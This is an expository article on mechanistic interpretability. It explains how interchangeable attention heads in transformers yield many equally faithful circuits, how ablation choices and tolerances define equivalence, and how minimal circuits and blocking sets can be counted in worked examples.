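# Non-unique circuits in transformers: interchangeable attention heads and how equivalent circuits are counted

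## What a circuit is and what it means to swap an attention head

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what its internal parts do. Its best-known product is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers claim produces one behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence with the right name. Many published circuits come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and consist largely of attention heads, which move information from one word to another. If another head could do the same job as one in the circuit, swapping it in would give a second circuit that explains the behaviour equally well, and it would be less clear what researchers had learned by finding the first.

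### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for coming next. At each position in the text the model carries along a vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that act on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, layer $i$ computes

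$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}),$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads of that layer have added their outputs.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, a head in the last layer directly reads the contribution of a head in the first layer, along with those of all components in between. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents these connections as a graph. If a component computes $f(a+b)$, the graph has one edge from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$. An attention head therefore receives an edge from every component in earlier layers, but none from other heads in its own layer. An MLP block receives an edge from every component in earlier layers and from each head in its own layer, and the final output receives an edge from every component.

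A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computation graph, consisting of some of the nodes or some of the edges, together with the claim that they produce the behaviour being studied. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs, its graph has 32,491 edges, which agrees with the figure of about 32,000 in Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

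An attention head first computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream at every position $j$. For the current position $i$, it then forms a weighted average of those vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i to the stream at that position. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head attends. They come from a separate pair of matrices, which compare a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from position $j$. Where a head attends is therefore independent of what it copies from there, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so two heads can attend to the same word and write quite different information about it to the stream.

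Attention heads may not be the right units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single head can respond to several unrelated things, much as single neurons do. A head's job can therefore be defined only for a particular set of inputs. Two heads that are interchangeable on one kind of sentence may have little in common on others.

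### The indirect object task

One such set of inputs recurs throughout the literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. They generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names.

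If A stands for the answer and B for the other name, the example above has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, then the answer, Mary). Exchanging the first two names gives BABA. A test set needs both orders, because a model that always repeated the second name in the prompt would get every BABA prompt right. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit Wang and colleagues published scores systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones.

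Two common scores for an answer are accuracy and logit difference. Chen and colleagues define accuracy for this task as the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the other. The model ranked the correct name above the other on 99.3% of prompts but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since much of the rest went to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The two accuracy figures need not conflict, because a model can rank the correct name above the other and still rank a third word above both.

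In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer logit difference to other metrics, at least while a researcher is still looking for the relevant parts of the model. Logit difference captures partial contributions, and it is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both names equally. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so a substitute head that makes half of the original's contribution could halve the logit difference and leave accuracy at 100%. However, logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong name's logit.

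### Ablation

To run a circuit on its own, researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and ablate every component outside the circuit, which means replacing the component's output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on a different input.

These replacements delete different information. Replacing a head's output with zeros also removes its average, which later components may depend on as a constant offset. Means and resampled values preserve whatever is constant across the reference inputs and delete only what varies. For IOI, Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template, using prompts with three unrelated names. This ablation removed the information about which name had occurred twice but preserved the sentence's grammar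 and the fact that a name should come next.

Whether a neuron counts as part of a circuit can depend on what value replaces its own in the test. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked out 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Replacing them with their average, or with their values on other questions, changed almost nothing, because the neurons hardly varied from question to question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical magnitude of 2.53.

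Miller and colleagues report a case similar to Yavuz's, but for the input to an attention head rather than for neurons. They used a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because its designers compiled it from a program. The only information the model uses from one edge is the positions of the tokens. That edge must stay in the circuit under zero ablation, but it can be removed under resampling because the positions are the same for every input. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that decide a name should come next should use zero ablation, while one who only wants to know how the model chooses between the names should use mean ablation.

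An ablation experiment must also specify what to overwrite. Ablating a node overwrites a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge overwrites it for only one. Miller and colleagues count six such decisions, and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way. The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference with the method Wang and colleagues used, but typically well over 100% when the experiment ablates edges instead of nodes. Whether head B can replace head A therefore depends on the ablation and the score as well as the model, and the answer may change if either the ablation or the score does.

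### Sufficiency and necessity

Ablation with values from another input is one half of a more general technique, activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the first, the researcher uses a clean prompt and saves the internal values. The second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the information relevant to the behaviour. In the third, the researcher copies the value of a chosen component from one run into the other and observes the output. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for it.

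The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, which may need both inputs (an AND gate) or just either one (an OR gate).

| How the third component uses A and B | Clean value for A alone, in a corrupted run | Corrupted value for A alone, in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
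| Needs either (OR) | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Interchangeable heads are a case of OR. Someone who corrupts A and B one at a time will see no effect and could conclude that neither head matters, although corrupting both at once would destroy the behaviour. Someone who uses denoising will find that A is sufficient, and may stop there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies this as a standard overstatement, in which researchers show that intervening on certain components is enough to shift the output, then present those components as "the" mechanism, implying that they are necessary and that nothing else would do.

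### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers decide how close is close enough, and Wang and colleagues' own circuit of 26 heads falls 13% short of the whole model's performance. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backup components. To test this, researchers repeatedly remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, choosing a different set each time, and check that performance drops by a similar amount in both. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. In the strict sense, this means that removing any part or set of parts makes the circuit unfaithful, but Wang and colleagues use a looser test.

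Their toy example shows that these standards can conflict. In it, a model runs two identical, separate chains of components in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either chain alone is faithful, and it is also strictly minimal if it has no idle parts. But it is not complete, because deleting that chain leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model still works after the same deletion by using the other chain. The two chains together are complete but not strictly minimal, since one of them could be removed. So no circuit in this model is both complete and strictly minimal, and there are two equally good minimal circuits.

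### Three things called swapping heads

"Swapping heads" can mean three different operations, and only one of them bears directly on whether a circuit is unique.

Researchers label heads by layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, but the number within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that exchanging all the weights of two heads in the same layer only reorders this sum, so the output is the same for every input. The heads must be exchanged whole. In a numerical check in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), exchanging a single coordinate between two heads changed what the attention layer computed. In some newer models, groups of heads share keys and values, and according to *LEMON* (2026), these heads can be renumbered only within their group. Trott (2025)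 concludes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in two models, even if they have the same design and training data.

**Substitution** changes the proposed circuit and leaves the model as it is. The researcher replaces head A with head B on the list of components to keep, ablates everything not on the new list, and measures the behaviour again. If the score stays within the tolerance, B can stand in for A. The result means little without a control, in which the researcher removes A and adds nothing. If the score still stays within the tolerance, the circuit never needed A, and B's success is no evidence that B does what A did. When the circuit is made of edges, the researcher must also decide which connections B receives. If A is in layer 9 and feeds a head in layer 10,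 a substitute in layer 10 can't feed that head, so it may be able to take over only some of what A did.

**Replacing an activation.** The third operation takes the value that a head produces on one input and inserts it while the model processes another. The model and the list of components stay the same. Resample ablation does this, and Conmy and colleagues, among others, call it an interchange intervention. Suppose a head's output on a sentence where the right answer is "John" is inserted while the model processes a sentence where the right answer is "Mary", and the model now answers "John". Then that output carried information that determines which name the model chooses. The experiment shows what a head's output represents, and it does not involve a second head.

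Whether a circuit is unique depends mainly on whether heads can substitute for one another, though how the heads are numbered can also matter. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts from the full graph and goes through the edges one at a time, deleting each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Suppose heads A and B are in the same layer and either can do a certain job. If the algorithm reaches A's edge first, it deletes that edge because B can still do the job, and it then has to keep B's edge. In the opposite order, it keeps A's edge and deletes B's. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as an adjustable setting and mention one case in which it affected their results. In their experiments, ACDC went from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, so renumbering the heads could reverse the order in which it reaches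 A and B without changing what the model does.

Suppose attention heads A and B can each do the same job, and a circuit needs only one of them. If a search returns A, the result shows only that A is enough when combined with the rest of the circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that the field has largely taken such results to mean more, on the unstated assumption that each ability of a model has a single mechanism, or very nearly so.

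## How interchangeable heads produce a class of circuits, and how to count it

If a behaviour depends on several jobs and each job has spare heads, the number of possible circuits multiplies, because any choice of heads for one job can be combined with any choice for the others. A model with only a few spare heads can therefore have dozens of circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, which together form a circuit class. The size of the class depends on how many heads can do each job, how many each job needs, and what a researcher means by "equally well".

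### What equivalence depends on

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce the test of a circuit to a single yes-or-no function, $\Phi(C, G)$, which is true when circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $G$. They leave open what "faithful" means. A typical version is

$$\Phi(C,G) \text{ is true if } |s(C)-s(G)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is an average score over a set of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. To compute $s(C)$, a researcher ablates everything outside $C$. Five choices go into the formula: the behaviour, the inputs, the ablation, the measure and the tolerance. Changing any of them can change which circuits pass.

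The inputs alone can make a large difference. For each of ten questions about capital cities, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, set each of their 4,096 subsets to zero in turn, and looked for the smallest subsets that did at least half as much damage as all 12 together. The number of these smallest subsets ranged from 15 to 306, depending on the question. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related problem, in which replacing the examples that represent a concept with others that have the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit.

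An average score can also hide differences between circuits. Two IOI circuits might have the same average logit difference even though one does better on ABBA prompts and the other on BABA prompts. They belong to the same class if the researcher compares averages, but not if the circuits must match the model on every prompt.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) crossed seven analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so it would be a mistake to pool circuits found under different choices and call the result a class.

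### Why "close enough" does not define a class

Equivalence has to be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Closeness within a tolerance isn't transitive. Suppose three IOI circuits, A, B and C, have average logit differences of 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6, and a researcher treats two circuits as equivalent if their scores differ by at most 0.35. Then A matches B and B matches C, but A and C differ by 0.6, so they don't match. A researcher who substituted one head at a time and compared each new circuit only with the previous one could stay within the tolerance at every step and still end up with a circuit that barely does the task.

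Requiring exact equality would solve the problem. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this for explanations of a model in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This relation is transitive, but nobody can check all possible models, so their algorithm estimates it with a score from 0 to 1. They tested it on models that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with two algorithms that count instead. Using a cut-off to turn such scores into a yes or no again tests only for closeness within a tolerance.

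Requiring interchangeable attention heads to have exactly equal outputs is too strict to be useful. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that the heads of a layer are linearly independent if no two of them compute attention scores in the same way and none has scores that are always zero. So two such heads must differ on some input, if both write anything at all. The proof allows any sequence of vectors as input, including many that no text would produce, so the two heads could still agree closely on every IOI prompt. They would then be interchangeable only for those prompts and within some tolerance.

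The practical solution is to compare every circuit with a fixed reference. If a circuit must score within 0.35 of the full model's score of 3.56, then circuits that score 3.3 and 3.6 are in the class and one that scores 3.0 is not. Because each circuit is compared only with the full model, a bad circuit can't enter the class through a chain of small differences between circuits. However, two circuits in the class can differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance.

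### The count

Call the heads that can fill one job a role group. Suppose job $r$ has $m_r$ such heads and needs any $k_r$ of them. A minimal circuit contains exactly $k_r$ heads for that job, because with fewer the job fails, and with more the researcher could remove one. There are $\binom{m_r}{k_r}$ ways to choose them. If the choice for one job doesn't affect the others, the number of minimal circuits is the product over all jobs:

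$$N_{\text{minimal}} = \prod_r \binom{m_r}{k_r}.$$

A faithful circuit may contain more heads than it needs, so for each job it can have any number from $k_r$ to $m_r$:

$$N_{\text{faithful}} = \prod_r \sum_{j=k_r}^{m_r} \binom{m_r}{j}.$$

Take a behaviour with three jobs and nine heads.

| Job | Heads that can do it | Heads needed | Minimal choices | Sufficient choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
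| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 |
| All three | 9 | 4 | 3 × 2 × 6 = 36 | 7 × 3 × 11 = 231 |

The behaviour has 36 minimal circuits of four heads each, and 231 faithful circuits, which is 45% of the 512 possible subsets of the nine heads. No minimal circuit can contain another, so nine heads allow at most 126 minimal circuits, whatever jobs the heads do.

All 36 minimal circuits do the same three jobs, but no head appears in all of them. A head that can do job $r$ appears in a fraction $k_r/m_r$ of the circuits, which is a third for job 1 and a half for jobs 2 and 3. A head appears in every circuit only if its job has no spare heads, meaning $m_r = k_r$.

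Now draw two minimal circuits at random. For each job, the first contains $k_r$ heads, and each of those has a probability of $k_r/m_r$ of being in the second. The expected number of shared heads is

$$\sum_r \frac{k_r^2}{m_r} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{4}{4} \approx 1.83$$

out of four. Dividing the shared heads by the heads found in either circuit gives an average overlap of about 0.33. Someone who ran two searches and saw so little overlap might conclude that the model has two mechanisms, when in this example it has one mechanism with spare parts.

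A substitution test covers only part of the class. Swapping one head in any of the 36 circuits for another from the same role group can produce seven other circuits: two by changing a head for job 1, one for job 2 and four for job 3. Of the other 28 circuits, 26 share only one or two heads with the starting circuit, and two share none.

Each irrelevant head doubles the number of faithful circuits, because a faithful circuit stays faithful with or without it, but leaves the number of minimal circuits unchanged. If nine of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were the heads in this example and the other 135 were irrelevant, the model would have $231 \times 2^{135}$ faithful circuits, or about $10^{43}$, but still only 36 minimal ones. The number of faithful circuits therefore mostly reflects the size of the model. The number of minimal circuits is more informative, but 144 heads have too many subsets to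 find it by testing them all.

Engineers have long studied the same structure in machines with backup parts. *Efficient multicut enumeration* (2017) covers systems that fail once $k$ of their $n$ components have failed. These include series systems, which fail when any one component fails, and parallel systems, which fail only when every component has failed. A role group fails once it has lost $m_r - k_r + 1$ heads. Job 3, for example, still works after losing any two of its four heads, but fails after losing three.

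### What breaks the formula

The formulas assume that the jobs are independent, that the heads in a role group are equally strong, and that adding a head to a working circuit never harms it, but all three assumptions can fail in real models.

Jobs are not independent if one head can do two of them. Suppose head $h$ can do both job 1 and job 2, heads $a$ and $b$ can do only job 1, and head $c$ only job 2. The formula would give $3 \times 2 = 6$ minimal choices for the two jobs, but there are only three: $h$ alone, $a$ with $c$, and $b$ with $c$.

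The connections between heads can also make jobs depend on each other. *Structure functions and minimal path sets* (2014) gives an example from reliability theory with five components, whose smallest working sets are {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. If these were attention heads, 1 and 2 might do an early job and 4 and 5 a late one. Head 4 can use what head 1 writes, and head 5 what head 2 writes, but the other pairings work only if head 3 converts the signal. Applied to the two jobs, the formula happens to give the right number of circuits, four, but two of the circuits it predicts, {1, 5} and {2, 4}, don't work. Replacing head 4 with head 5 in {1, 4} would break the circuit, even though head 5 does the same job after head 2.

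Even jobs that use separate heads and connections share one thing, the tolerance. Suppose the four heads of job 3 each add 0.4 to the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and consider that job alone:

| Tolerance | Heads a researcher can remove | Heads needed | Minimal choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 35% | 3 | 1 | 4 |

As the tolerance loosens, the number of minimal choices rises and then falls. At a 25% tolerance, the allowed loss is 0.89. Removing two heads uses 0.8 of that, which leaves only about 0.09 for losses in the other jobs. The product formula is exact only if heads beyond the number needed add nothing to the score.

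If heads differ in strength, the number a job needs depends on which heads are used. Suppose the heads of job 3 have strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the job needs a total of 3. The strong head can do it alone, or the three weak ones can do it together. The behaviour now has 12 minimal circuits instead of 36, six with three heads and six with five. A single weak head can't replace the strong one, although all four contribute to the same job. *Rational expectations as a tool for predicting failure* (2021) studies systems of this type, known in engineering as weighted k-out-of-n systems. In general, a product of binomial coefficients can't count the minimal circuits in such systems, so counting them requires listing the working sets.

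Yavuz found something close to a weighted system among neurons. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, over the right one. The sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90 in three models, but the neurons were far from equal. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third, and the result depended on which neurons were overwritten as well as how many. Overwriting all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it, while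 in the other 11 any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron.

The assumption that added heads are harmless fails for heads that lower the right answer's score, since including one can push a circuit outside the tolerance. It can also fail for helpful heads, because they can raise the circuit's score too far. For example, Miller and colleagues' versions of the IOI circuit that recovered well over 100% of the model's logit difference would fail a test that requires a score close to the model's own. Engineers usually exclude such cases by definition. According to *Rational expectations as a tool for predicting failure*, the failure of one part of a "coherent" system can't improve the whole.

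A class of circuits can also exist without any role groups. Chen and colleagues prove that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap because different sets of components can add up to nearly the same result. For example, if 20 components each add between −0.5 and 0.5 to a score, they have about a million subsets, whose totals all lie between −10 and 10. Dividing that range into 2,000 steps of 0.01 puts more than 500 subsets in each step on average. If the right answer outscores the others by a clear margin, differences this small don't change the model's answer.

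In such a class, different sums happen to come out alike, without any head taking over another's job. How often this can happen depends on the measure. If the totals had to agree on each of ten prompts, the same million subsets would be spread over $2{,}000^{10}$ possible combinations of steps, so agreement by chance would be very rare. A real model has many more subsets, but the comparison suggests that matching on each prompt is better evidence of a shared job than matching on average.

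### Renumbered heads are not new circuits

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the heads of GPT-2 small can be numbered in $(12!)^{12}$, or about $10^{104}$, ways. Renumbering only changes the names of the heads, so these numberings shouldn't be counted as separate circuits. If they were, every circuit would look far from unique.

Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if renumbering the heads and making certain changes inside each head turns one into the other. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes the changes on the output side. Replacing $W_V$ with $S^{-1}W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S$, where $S$ is an invertible matrix, preserves the product $W_O W_V$ and therefore what the head writes. A similar change is possible for queries and keys. Tran and colleagues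 find that rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their place in the text, allows fewer changes to queries and keys, but the heads can still be in any order.

Renumbering must keep each head's coordinates together, and few reorderings of a layer's coordinates do. *Interfaces and Modules* gives the example of a layer with two heads of four coordinates each, where only 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders keep both heads whole.

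The 36 circuits in the example are distinct sets of heads in a single model with fixed numbering, and the heads have different weights. Renumbering would rename the heads in all 36 circuits without merging any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also distinguish having several circuits for one function from having several weight settings that perform equally well, and from the way some models compensate after a researcher has damaged them. The formulas count the several circuits in one undamaged model.

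### When one job is spread over several heads

Treating heads as a role group assumes that those heads do a particular job and that some of them can do it without the rest. If the job is instead spread so widely that every head is necessary, then $k_r = m_r$, the binomial coefficient is 1, and the job adds no alternatives to the class, even if the heads look similar.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies how such sharing arises. It uses transformers trained on sequences in which several hidden factors change independently, so the correct computation for each factor is known in advance. The task constrained only the sum of the heads' contributions. Some heads specialised in one factor, while others combined to handle a factor or contributed to several. The outcome depended partly on the number of heads and on the course of training. The way heads divide the sum can vary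 while a model is learning. In a finished model the weights fix each head's share, so a head that supplies 30% of a sum can't replace one that supplies the other 70%.

Heads can also look interchangeable because they attend to the same place. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an example in a small language model with four layers of six heads each. The paper breaks weight matrices into simple parts that can extend over several heads. In the second layer, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights together direct attention to the previous token. Five of the six heads take part at least weakly, and removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Judged by attention alone, these five heads form a role group.

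But what the heads read from the previous token differed about as much as random matrices would, or slightly more. Each head seems to carry a different part of the information, perhaps because one head is too narrow to carry all of it. If so, replacing one head with another would copy the wrong information from the right token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* treats this as weak evidence, because the measured effects were small and the comparison does not test any substitution directly.

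*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) tested induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and the previous-token heads that supply them with information. Among heads of the same kind, exchanging the matrices that control attention hardly lowered the probability of correct predictions, and neither did exchanging the matrices that control what a head copies. These heads are approximately exchangeable, apparently because they work in a shared low-dimensional subspace. However, all of them stayed in the model throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them is spare. Only removing heads could show that, and the answer affects the count of circuits. If a task needs any four of five exchangeable heads, there are five minimal sets of heads, but if it needs all five, there is only one.

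### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. Its six components are

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components by XOR. Equal terms cancel in pairs, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

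A faithful circuit is *quasi-minimal* if removing at least one of its components would make it unfaithful. It is *locally minimal* if removing any single component would do so. The circuit {$v_1, v_2, v_3$} is locally minimal because removing any one of the three changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful alone. A *subset-minimal* circuit is faithful and contains no smaller faithful circuit. The 36 circuits above are minimal in this sense. Another example is {$v_2, v_4$}, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ and neither component works alone. A faithful circuit is *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components. Here, only {$v_1$} qualifies.

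Hadad and colleagues present the circuit with components $v_1$ to $v_5$ as only quasi-minimal. This is a mistake because removing any one of the five changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal. A correct example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal would be {$v_1, v_6$}, where $v_6$ can be removed without changing the output but $v_1$ cannot.

Both the toy network and the nine-head example are small enough to count by hand:

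| Kind of circuit | XOR network (64 subsets) | Nine heads (512 subsets) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 16 | 231 |
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | 211 |
| Locally minimal | 8 | 36 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | 36 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | 36 |

A paper that reports a "minimal" circuit for the XOR network could therefore mean one of 16 circuits or the only one that qualifies, depending on the definition. In the nine-head example, the three strictest definitions agree. Local and subset minimality agree because adding heads never makes a circuit worse, and cardinal minimality agrees with them because the heads within each role group are equally strong.

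### When searching one component at a time is enough

Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is faithful too. The test is monotonic in the nine-head example but not in the XOR network, where {$v_1$} is faithful and {$v_1, v_2$} is not.

Monotonicity matters because most automated searches remove components one at a time. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, a single such pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass ended at a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$. Some component would then be in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the search tested that component, all of $C'$ was still present, so by monotonicity the circuit would have stayed faithful without it. The search would have removed it, which contradicts its being in $C$.

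As with ACDC, the order determines which circuit the search finds. In the nine-head example, the search keeps the heads that come last in each role group. Each of the 36 circuits results from 10,080 of the 362,880 possible orders.

Without monotonicity, a search that removes one component at a time can keep components the network doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues construct a network that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The first two terms cancel and could be removed together, but removing only one changes the output, so the search keeps both.

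Researchers disagree about how to treat such a pair. By the standard of subset minimality, neither component belongs in the circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* counts both as important, because removing any combination of unimportant parts should preserve the model's output, and that includes removing one of the two without the other. This amounts to building monotonicity into the definition of an explanation. The paper's decomposition of a small language model only partly met this requirement. The output stayed fairly close to the original when an algorithm spent 20 steps searching for the most damaging combination of unimportant parts to remove, but was far from it after 160 steps.

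Hadad and colleagues instead require a circuit to stay faithful whatever values the components outside it take, within a range that includes all the values they could take on the chosen inputs, in any combination. Adding a component can't break a circuit that passes this test, because the added component takes its true value and the smaller circuit already passed with that value in place. They applied a test of this type to image recognition circuits, using software that can prove properties of a network. In a CIFAR-10 model, which sorts small pictures into ten categories, 46% of the circuits found by an ordinary search with zero ablation passed. A search that used the stricter test at every step found circuits of about the same size, and all of them passed. However, each run took about an hour and a half, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary search, and current verification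 software can't handle large language models.

### Blocking sets

The same class has a second description, in terms of what destroys the behaviour. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. In the nine-head example, blocking the behaviour means making one job impossible by removing $m_r - k_r + 1$ of its heads. There is one way to do this for job 1 (remove all three heads), one way for job 2 (remove both), and four ways for job 3 (remove any three of the four). That makes six minimal blocking sets. The general formula is

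$$N_{\text{blocking}} = \sum_r \binom{m_r}{m_r-k_r+1}.$$

A circuit must do every job, so the total number of circuits is the product of the number of ways to do each job. Disabling any one job is enough to block every circuit, so the total number of blocking sets is the sum of the number for each job. A researcher could therefore describe the class more briefly by listing its six blocking sets than its 36 circuits.

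The minimal circuits can be derived from the blocking sets, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. A set of heads that hits all six blocking sets must include at least one of the three heads for job 1, at least one of the two for job 2, and at least two of the four for job 3. If it had only one head for job 3, it would contain none of the other three, which form a blocking set. There are therefore $3 \times 2 \times 6 = 36$ minimal hitting sets, and they are exactly the minimal circuits. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of the 36 circuits are the six blocking sets.

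Hadad and colleagues prove this duality for the smallest circuits and the smallest blocking sets, assuming the test is monotonic. The version for all minimal sets is an older result in combinatorics. The same duality appears in reliability theory, between minimal "path sets" that keep a system working and minimal "cut sets" that make it fail, as in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*.

The duality also gives a way to search. Hadad and colleagues remove each component from the full model, then each pair, then each triple, and record which removals break it. The smallest set that includes at least one component from every recorded removal can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. In the nine-head example, removing single heads would break nothing, since every job has a spare. The only pair whose removal would break the model is the two heads for job 2, which shows that a circuit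 needs at least one head. Testing triples would find the other five blocking sets and raise the minimum to four heads, the correct size, after at most 129 tests in total. In their experiments with image models, Hadad and colleagues stopped at triples, and some of the circuits that their simpler search had found matched this minimum size.

This method relies on monotonicity because it infers blocking sets from damage to the full model. In the XOR network, removing $v_2$ alone breaks the full model, but {$v_2$} is not a blocking set, since {$v_1$} still works. The minimal blocking sets are {$v_1, v_2, v_3$} and {$v_1, v_4, v_5$}, and their minimal hitting sets are the network's five subset-minimal circuits, three of which do not contain $v_2$.

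## Counting every circuit in networks small enough to search

The count of 36 minimal circuits in the nine-head example depends on assumptions about which heads can do which job. In a trained network nobody knows the jobs in advance, but if the network is small enough, a researcher can run every possible circuit alone and count the ones that work. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with multilayer perceptrons (plain networks made of layers of neurons) trained on logic gates such as XOR.

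Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a network is identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the standards researchers apply. They borrowed the question from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. They divide an explanation into the circuit, which is where in the network the computation happens, and the algorithm it carries out.

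Researchers can start with "where" by looking for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then trying to read its neurons as steps of an algorithm. They can also start with "what" by choosing a candidate algorithm and looking for places in the network that hold its intermediate values. They then test each of these places with interchange interventions, checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

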